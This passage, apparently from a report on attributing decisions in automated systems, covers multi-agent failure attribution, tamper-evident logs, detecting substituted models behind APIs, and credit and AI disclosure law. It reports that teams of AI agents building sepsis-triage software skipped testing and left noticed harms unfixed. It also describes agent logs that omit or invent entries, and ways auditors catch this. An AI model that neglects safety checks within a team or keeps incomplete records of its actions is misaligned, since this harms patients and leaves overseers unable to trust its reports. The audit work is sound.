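The restored system must also match the original, including the position of its random-number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed this, because they always agreed. Saving the generator's position removed every difference.

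### When experts blame different steps

An attribution counts as correct if it matches the experts' label, but experts often find the label hard to choose. Who&When's experts were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers, depending on the annotator, and settled those cases by discussion. Before discussion, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

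*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) preserves experts' disagreements about which steps contributed to a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of this disagreement may be because one expert was stricter than another, but experts can also disagree about what the team of agents should have done. If one expects a web search first and another thinks writing code is a reasonable start, they will blame different steps for the same failure.

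In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several valid explanations, and that benchmarks with one correct answer underrate language models. They asked each model for three separate diagnoses, combined these into a ranking of steps, and compared it with the experts' ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatically built teams, where random rankings scored 0.31, and 0.44 on Magentic-One, where random rankings scored 0.13. The model was much less reliable on Magentic-One's longer logs, even when the test allowed for disagreement.

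An operator that reports only the top-ranked step would hide this disagreement. The operator would be more accurate if it stated how many independent diagnoses identified that step, and whether reruns with the step corrected succeeded more often than unchanged reruns.

### Failures that no agent owns

Sometimes the mistake is something no agent did. In the November 2026 study *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

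In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a team fail to act on problems they would act on alone. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they did notice. Each agent stayed within its assigned task, so none checked the whole system. Staying within a task is often sensible, though, because an agent that changes other agents' work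 can also cause harm.

Across the models, the single agent's safety score was 24.1 points higher than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points. This result is not conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign those behaviours at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well.

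The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the safety score by an average of 26.4 points compared with the ordinary team. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised it by 31.8 points and was the most reliable approach in both tasks. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

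In the ordinary team, every programmer could complete the assigned part correctly and the software could still miss most of the sepsis cases. An investigator who looked for a faulty step might find none, or might blame whichever programmer wrote the final threshold. It would be more accurate to blame the way the manager divided the work, or the people who designed the team without assigning anyone to test the result. Once a safety lead has that job, an investigator can attribute a missing test to a particular agent.

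## Checking from outside whether a disclosure is true

An operator that knows which component made a decision may still misreport it. The operator writes both the log and the disclosure, and it may gain from a false report. A lender that describes an automatic denial as a human decision may avoid extra duties to the applicant. A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one.

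Careful reading is an unreliable way to tell whether a log has been altered. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records of AI agents' work, then had three people judge every copy, altered or untouched. By majority vote, the judges noticed the change in 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones. The team also inspected 16 software frameworks for running agents and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework that wrote it.

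An outsider also needs a claim precise enough to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person reviews our denials" doesn't meet these requirements. "For every denial issued in March, a reviewer opened the credit file before confirming it" comes much closer to meeting them. One proven exception contradicts that claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the list of March denials is complete. If a necessary record is lost, the verdict is "undecidable".

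### Tamper-evident logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes it. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. Here is a chain for the applicant who scored 655, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy rule fired | Entry 1 | a41 |
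| 2 | Score: 655 | Entry 2 and a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | Reviewer opened the file and confirmed the denial | Entry 3 and 7c9 | e02 |

Suppose the lender later changes the score to 605 to make the denial look better justified. Entry 2 now produces a different fingerprint, so entry 3 no longer matches. The lender can recalculate both, but then the chain no longer ends in e02. A regulator who stored e02 on the day of the decision would notice. If nobody outside stored it, the lender can replace the whole chain undetected.

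If the reviewer never opened the file and entry 3 was false when the software wrote it, the chain still verifies. Because the fingerprints cover only the entries that exist, the chain also verifies if the reviewer overturned the denial, a manager reinstated it, and the software logged neither step.

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made aider omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain protected by a secret key exposed all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries after the log was written. The attackers didn't have the key, but an operator that keeps its own log usually does, so the result is better evidence of protection from intruders than of the operator's honesty.

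A dishonest operator could also show one log to the regulator and another to the applicant. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes having many independent witnesses sign each new entry. With more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 of them colluding couldn't help the operator pass off two versions.

Checking can be quick. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, describes arranging the fingerprints in a tree. The proof that no earlier entry has disappeared then grows only with the logarithm of the log's length, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of roughly 20 fingerprints. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, already works this way.

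### A second record from someone else

Catching an omission requires a record that the operator didn't write. In an example by Zhao, an AI agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and the log's chain passes verification. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. But the gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

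Dai and colleagues built a general version of this check. Software outside the agent recorded its exchanges with the language model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They compared this record with the agent's own log, looking for events missing from the log and log entries with no matching event. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the search for invented entries raised no false alarms.

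It also found omissions that nobody had planted. When a model sends the coding agent SWE-agent several tool calls in one reply, the agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. The agent had rejected replies for this or one similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. An investigator using the ordinary log could blame the model for skipping a step it had attempted.

An operator controls its own ledger, so it could falsify that too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every one matched. For a lender, outside sources might include the credit bureau's record of the file it sent and the model provider's bill, which shows which model answered. Neither would show whether the reviewer read anything.

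### Testing which model answered

A customer who receives only text can still test whether it came from the model the seller named. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. Researchers had used these resellers in at least 187 papers. The study sent selected questions to 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as serving one model) at three resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test. At two resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5's were closer to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, than to those of GPT-5.

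The test's error rates come from six endpoints set up with known models. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 failures. But the six endpoints covered only three kinds of substitution, and the error rates may be higher for others.

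Detection is harder when the seller substitutes only some answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the named model on their own computer and measure how surprising it finds each answer:

```
z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)
```

For each token, s measures how improbable the token is under the model, H is the expected value of s at that point, and σ² is its variance. The sums run over the whole answer. The method first adjusts for the seller's temperature setting, since honest sellers choose different ones, then counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal curve, an average of about 0.3 in 200 honest answers would be above 3. Honest sellers' other settings produce more, so the test allows between five and eight, depending on the model and answer length.

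These are the detection rates for 200 requests when a substitute answers 10% of them:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
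| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the sample to 400 raised the rates for the outside host to 62% and 93%, but the 0% rate did not change. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. A test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Two older tests, set to allow for the same honest variation, never detected a 10% substitution in 200 short answers.

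The test can give a positive result even when the model is the right one. One seller openly added its own system prompt to the right model, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. In a hybrid system, a change in the model's instructions could therefore be mistaken for a change of model. A fingerprint can also match when something other than the model's name has changed. Zhang and colleagues identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google. The fingerprint couldn't show what had changed.

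Researchers also disagree about what counts as a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely to save money. Mei and colleagues consider it honest to serve an 8-bit copy. This disagreement matters less in practice because the text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell compressed copies from the originals did no better than guessing.

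A seller who recognises test questions can cheat by sending them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for questions that look like ordinary traffic.

Closed models pose a different problem because outsiders can't run them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers models such as Claude and GPT by taking fingerprints from reference endpoints. This method can expose a dishonest reseller, but not the developer if the developer's own service is the reference. It therefore wouldn't have detected OpenAI's unannounced switches in September 2025.

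All these tests evaluate answers in batches. They might show that a lender's supplier substitutes one letter in ten, but not whether a particular applicant received a substituted letter.

### Attestation and proofs of computation

Secure hardware can link an individual answer to a model. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. An outsider can compare the fingerprint in that statement with the published fingerprint of the named model. If the protected area also signs each answer, the outsider can check that the answer came from that software. The outsider still has to trust the chip's maker, and a filter running outside the protected area could have chosen which requests reached it.

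A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check a model's computation mathematically instead of trusting the chip that ran it. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and then, with each output, supplies a proof that those weights produced it from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights.

Cai and colleagues reported in 2025 that such proofs still carried substantial overhead for large language models. Secure hardware reduced performance less but required particular equipment and the provider's cooperation. The computation needed for a proof grows with the amount of arithmetic it covers, so proving a bankruptcy rule or a simple credit score should take far less computation than proving a letter written by a model with billions of weights. In the lender's system, the rule and the score are also the components that matter most to the applicant.

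A proof can also show that an agreed audit ran on particular data and models without disclosing either, and Li and colleagues cite systems that do this. Without revealing its scoring model, a lender could in principle prove that switching off the bankruptcy rule reverses a denial.

But neither method can establish that the input was true. The lender could prove that its rule ran exactly as written on a credit file containing someone else's bankruptcy. Neither method can verify the reviewer's judgment either, because a click on "confirm" is just another input in both the hardware and the proof.

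### Planted test cases

An auditor can check whether a log entry was true when it was written by creating the event it describes. For example, the auditor could submit some test applications with a high score and a bankruptcy on file, and others with a clean file and a score well below the cutoff. The lender's disclosures should name the bankruptcy rule for the first group and the score for the second. The auditor knows the right answer in each case without consulting the lender's log.

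If 5% of disclosures name the wrong component, a tester who submits 60 random cases has a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Catching rarer errors takes more cases, as it does when the lender samples its own unreviewed decisions. The 95% figure holds only if the test cases resemble real ones and the lender can't recognise them. The second condition is hard to meet in lending because an invented applicant needs a convincing credit file, which probably requires the credit bureau's help.

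Planted cases also work best when people would agree on which part of the system made the decision. If an applicant has both a bankruptcy and a low score, the auditor and the lender must first agree on what a correct disclosure would be. And a lender could pass every test while misreporting a kind of case that the auditor didn't think to plant.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest collection of self-reported attributions comes from online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts someone's content or account must give that person a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. It must also send a copy without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. According to Brandes, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

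One of the 35 fields in each statement records whether the platform detected the content automatically. Another records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. If a classifier flagged a post and a moderator removed it, the statement would therefore record that detection was automated and the decision was not. "Partially automated" is much less informative, because it covers both decisions that a person actually reviewed and decisions that a person merely approved.

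The database checks the form of an entry but not whether it is true. Brandes found one statement with "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform explained that it didn't know the content's date and had copied in the date of the decision so it could upload the statement.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most recent large audit. It compares all 630 million statements from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports the same platforms must publish. New templates had just made the two easier to compare.

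The platforms report implausibly different levels of automation. TikTok labelled about 91% of its decisions fully automated. X labelled almost none of its decisions automated, although it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram together submitted 237 million statements and labelled none of the decisions fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automated moderation. Earlier audits had found the same contradiction, including *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024), which analysed 131 million statements from November 2023.

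Even the number of actions often disagrees. These are the counts of restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
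| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's figures for advertisements reveal more about attribution. The two counts nearly match, at 48.98 million and 48.25 million, but the shares of automated actions differ by 1.5 on a scale with a maximum of 3.14, about as much as 100% differs from 54%. Missing statements can't explain much of that difference, so YouTube apparently described much the same decisions in two incompatible ways.

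Some of these mismatches may come from confusion rather than concealment. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of "solely", "partially" and "non-automated", since platforms seem to interpret them differently. Different counting rules or separate reporting teams could also produce mismatches. The comparison shows that the two accounts conflict, but not which one is right.

Agreement between the database and the report also wouldn't prove that either is accurate, because the platform writes both. If it left an action out of both, or mislabelled it in both, the figures would still match. The statements contain no personal data and can't be linked directly to particular posts, so researchers can't check them by looking at the posts. They would need the platform's internal logs, or test posts of their own whose handling they could follow from the start.

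## Laws that require the deciding part to be named

Outsiders can catch a false disclosure only if operators are required to disclose. US credit law has the most exact requirement. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders give reasons for refusing credit. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a Senate report which argued that having to explain decisions would discourage lenders from discriminating and would teach rejected applicants what to fix.

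### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, gives the lender 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The CFPB's official commentary requires those reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

When a lender uses both a score and a person's judgement, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the component that the applicant failed. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 620 and leaves scores of 620–660 to an underwriter. Applicants with higher scores pass the scoring stage, but the underwriter still checks their files.

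| Score | What happens | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | The score leads to a denial | Factors in the score |
| 700 | The score passes, but the underwriter refuses because of unstable income | What the underwriter reviewed, even if the score used the same factors |
| 645 | The score settles nothing, and the underwriter refuses | Both components |

The same rule applies if the person's assessment comes first.

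A lender can apply this rule by checking the trace for the stage at which the application failed, without replaying the decision. The result can therefore differ from that of the but-for test. For example, if the underwriter would have refused the third applicant even with a score of 700, the score made no difference, but the reasons must still come from both components.

In its notice to the applicant who scored 655, the lender must name the false bankruptcy record that triggered the automatic denial. To choose the right reasons, the lender has to identify whether a rule, a score or a person made the decision, but it doesn't have to include that in the notice. An applicant who reads "bankruptcy" can't tell whether anyone had the power to make an exception.

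The commentary also doesn't cover applicants who have both a bankruptcy and a failing score. The lender must disclose the automatic-denial factor and can't omit a principal reason that came from the score, so the safest notice lists both. If the software stops as soon as the bankruptcy triggers a denial, the notice can list only the bankruptcy.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to identify the credit bureau whose report it used, which helps the applicant trace the false entry. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the lender must also disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. The CFPB warns that disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the specific reasons for the denial.

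### Choosing reasons from a score

When an applicant scores below the cutoff, the lender still has to decide which factors to report. The CFPB describes two methods and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The first uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

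Here is how they work for an applicant who scored 600 when the cutoff was 640, with invented figures:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the cutoff | Gap | Average for everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 210 | 220 | 10 | 250 | 40 |
| Card balances | 120 | 145 | 25 | 150 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 135 | 5 | 140 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 140 | 142 | 2 | 145 | 5 |
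| Total | 600 | 642 | 42 | 685 | 85 |

The main reason is card balances under the first method and payment history under the second. Both rankings are acceptable, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things.

Neither ranking shows what would have been enough to get the loan. If the applicant's card balances had earned the near-cutoff average of 145 points, the total would have been 625, and the lender would still have refused the loan. The applicant would have needed to close the three largest gaps in that column to reach 640. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

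Many machine-learned scores don't give separate points for each factor, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned lenders not to use a model so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawal of the CFPB's warning did not change the underlying duty. Regulation B and its commentary still apply to machine-learned scores, and they contain no exception for models that lenders can't explain. A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), addressed whether lenders using AI could choose reasons from a sample checklist even if none matched the real ones. Whatever that circular's current status, the commentary already prohibits this because it requires accurate reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook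 notes that the instructions for the sample forms tell lenders to add or substitute reasons where necessary. Lenders generally must keep a consumer's application records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so an examiner has time to compare the stated reasons with the score.

### What other laws require

Laws outside US credit rules cover many more kinds of decisions, but most of them treat the automated part as a single unit.

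| Law | Who must be told, and when | What they must be told | Does it reach individual components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by a decision, if they ask | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only the AI system as a whole |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to a solely automated decision, usually within a month of asking | How the system used their data to reach the result | Sometimes, if the explanation requires it |
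| UK data protection law | People subject to a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No |
| California's rules | Consumers, before use and again if they ask | How the system uses its output, and the human's role | Partly, because it separates the human from the technology |
| Colorado's law | Consumers, before use and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | The technology's role in the decision | Yes, if the final rules keep a requirement in the August draft |

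#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) notes. Four of its articles bear on attribution. As adopted in 2024, they require the following:

- **Article 12:** a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Article 19:** the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
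- **Article 26:** the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must also keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.
- **Article 86:** a person whom a decision harms can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

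None of these articles requires the lender to work out which component determined the outcome. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, and not for credit systems. The biometric log must identify the people who verified each match.

The first three articles don't apply to lenders yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for credit assessment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. The articles will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

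Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. But the exemption for existing high-risk systems covers the whole Act except its outright bans. So if a lender refuses an applicant in December 2026, the applicant probably can't use Article 86.

Even when the Act applies in full, the applicant who scored 655 might have no right to an explanation under it. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, but the score favoured approval. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the lender could argue that the bankruptcy rule was not part of the AI system. The applicant would have a stronger claim if a supplier had sold the rule and the score as one product, so the right to an explanation could depend on how the supplier packaged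 its software.

#### GDPR access rights after *Dun & Bradstreet*

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court explained what this means. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

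The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. The agency couldn't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step in such detail that the customer couldn't follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

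Such an explanation for the false bankruptcy could be one sentence: "Without the bankruptcy on your file, we would have approved the loan." This applies the but-for test to an item of data. It points to the right part of the system without naming the rule, and a lender couldn't truthfully write the same sentence to an applicant who also had a failing score.

The right to this explanation depends on what the reviewer does. If the reviewer confirms whatever the software proposes, a court could treat the denial as solely automated. If the reviewer opens the credit file and considers the case, the decision probably isn't solely automated, and the applicant loses the right to an explanation of the rule. The SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can itself count as a decision, wouldn't help the applicant because the lender didn't base this refusal on the score. The applicant could still request a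 copy of their data and have the false entry corrected.

#### The human-involvement tests in the UK and California

UK data protection law has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

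If a significant decision counts as automated, the organisation must give the person information about it. It must also let the person comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act doesn't require the organisation to separate the effect of a rule from that of a score.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's three-part test with Colorado's approach. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. If any part is missing, the software counts as automated decision-making technology and the business must comply with the state's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

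A business must then tell consumers in advance what kind of output the system produces, whether that output is the only factor in the decision, and what role a human plays. Consumers can later ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced, and how the business used that output. The business generally has to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

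The reviewer who sees only the lender's proposal would fail the second part of the test, so California's rules would seem to cover the loan system. But the privacy law they are based on exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That probably includes most of what a consumer submits with a loan application. California's rules also don't apply to businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data use.

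Under the EU, UK and California tests, a lender that improves its human review may owe the applicant less explanation of the software. This gives lenders a reason to review cases properly, but also a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A careful reviewer can still miss a false bankruptcy record, and the applicant then has no right under these tests to learn that the proposed denial came from a rule.

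#### Colorado

Colorado's law avoids much of this problem because it applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about lending, housing, employment and several other fields, meaning that the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

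After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the technology's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data used. It must keep records for at least three years.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would also require the disclosure to cover the role of any human reviewers and other automated systems. In one of the department's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores from human interviewers.

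Our lender could meet that standard in a few sentences: "A rule found a bankruptcy on your credit file, and our software proposed a denial. Your score of 655 was above our cutoff of 640. A reviewer confirmed the denial but did not see the credit file." No other law discussed here would clearly require this much detail. The applicant could also ask the lender to correct the bankruptcy record and, where commercially reasonable, to have someone reconsider the decision. That person would have to examine the primary evidence and couldn't default to the system's output.

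The draft isn't final. The department issued a revised version on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The law requires final rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was suspended, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

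The rules also have to establish how to tell whether the technology influenced a decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the October draft's test. The draft presumes influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. An organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

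Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software independently. He's right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the organisation has the evidence needed to show independence and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the organisation produce it. The presumption also works well in the loan example. It covers the proposal to deny, which the reviewer saw and followed, and leaves out the score, which pointed towards approval.

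The bankruptcy rule could still be exempt. Crenshaw reports that an organisation can also rebut the presumption by pointing to a hard cutoff that it applies consistently, and a rule that refuses everyone with a bankruptcy may qualify. He also wants Colorado to exclude "if-then" rules altogether because they exercise no discretion. In the loan example, that would exclude the component that caused the denial, even though a simple rule can do as much damage as a learned model if the data is wrong.

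Colorado's law lets a lender use its federal credit notice instead of a separate state one, but only if the federal notice also meets the state's requirements. A notice that gives "bankruptcy" as the reason and doesn't mention the technology's role probably wouldn't be enough. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so applicants can't sue under it. If a violation can be fixed, the lender normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can bring a case.

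### Trade secrets and cost

Crenshaw argues that disclosing scores could expose the workings of proprietary models and help people commit fraud. He proposes that organisations disclose the categories of personal data behind a score but keep the score private. His concern about exposing models has some basis, because a competitor who collected enough scores along with the applicants' data could build an approximate copy of the model.

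A lender can tell an applicant that the bankruptcy rule led to the denial and that the applicant's score passed, without disclosing how the model calculates scores. US lenders have given reasons for credit denials since the 1970s without publishing their scoring formulas. The objection to disclosure is stronger when the deciding component is a fraud filter, because naming it could show a criminal what to change. Colorado's law doesn't require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention.

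The laws also differ on who decides what stays secret. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the EU court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. In Colorado, the organisation can withhold a trade secret on its own judgement but must tell the consumer it has done so. The law gives the consumer no way to make a court examine the claim.

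The cost objection mainly concerns tracing data through other companies. The October draft would require an organisation to name its sources of personal data and would presume that it knows where its suppliers got theirs. Crenshaw says that tracing data this far may be impossible for organisations that make large numbers of decisions. He also points out that the department has published no quantitative estimate of the costs, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties begin.

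Identifying the deciding component inside the lender's own system should be much easier than tracing a false bankruptcy back through a credit bureau to a court record. The rule, the score and the reviewer can produce only eight combinations of results, and the lender already needs to know which stage the application failed in order to write its Regulation B notice. The lender may not have access to the bureau's records.

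Crenshaw would prefer that organisations disclose only a category of source, such as "consumer reporting agencies". This applicant would then have to work out which bureau had the false entry, unless another law required the lender to name it. As a fallback, he proposes that organisations identify only the source that supplied the data directly, which would be enough for the applicant to take the dispute to the bureau. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked Colorado to strengthen its rules.

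## What disclosure does for users, overseers and accountability

An applicant who knows which credit bureau supplied a false bankruptcy can dispute the entry, but that knowledge is not enough to hold the lender to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, ombudsman or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public institutions in the EU, but the definition also fits a lender that answers to a regulator.

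Publishing information doesn't meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence".

The argument that accurate attribution supports accountability has four premises:

1. A forum has to know what happened before it can judge anyone's conduct.
2. It can understand a statement about which component decided.
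3. It can act on that statement, for example by asking further questions, reversing the decision or ordering a repair.
4. The named component leads to a person or organisation that must answer for it.

Few people would dispute that a forum needs the facts, but the evidence on the other premises is mixed.

### Whether people notice who did what

Patients seem to care about quite fine distinctions in how AI helps their doctor. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, ran two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people who imagined themselves at four eye consultations. In some versions, an AI highlighted features in the retinal images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when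 it also suggested a diagnosis.

In the second experiment, trust was again lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis and the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor had assessed the images first. A notice reading only "AI-assisted" would have hidden whether the AI suggested a diagnosis and whether the doctor assessed the images first. People's willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly, so the extra detail may change opinions more than behaviour.

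Job seekers also care about who decides, but they may misread a general description. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 Americans to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features.

| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 28.7 points |
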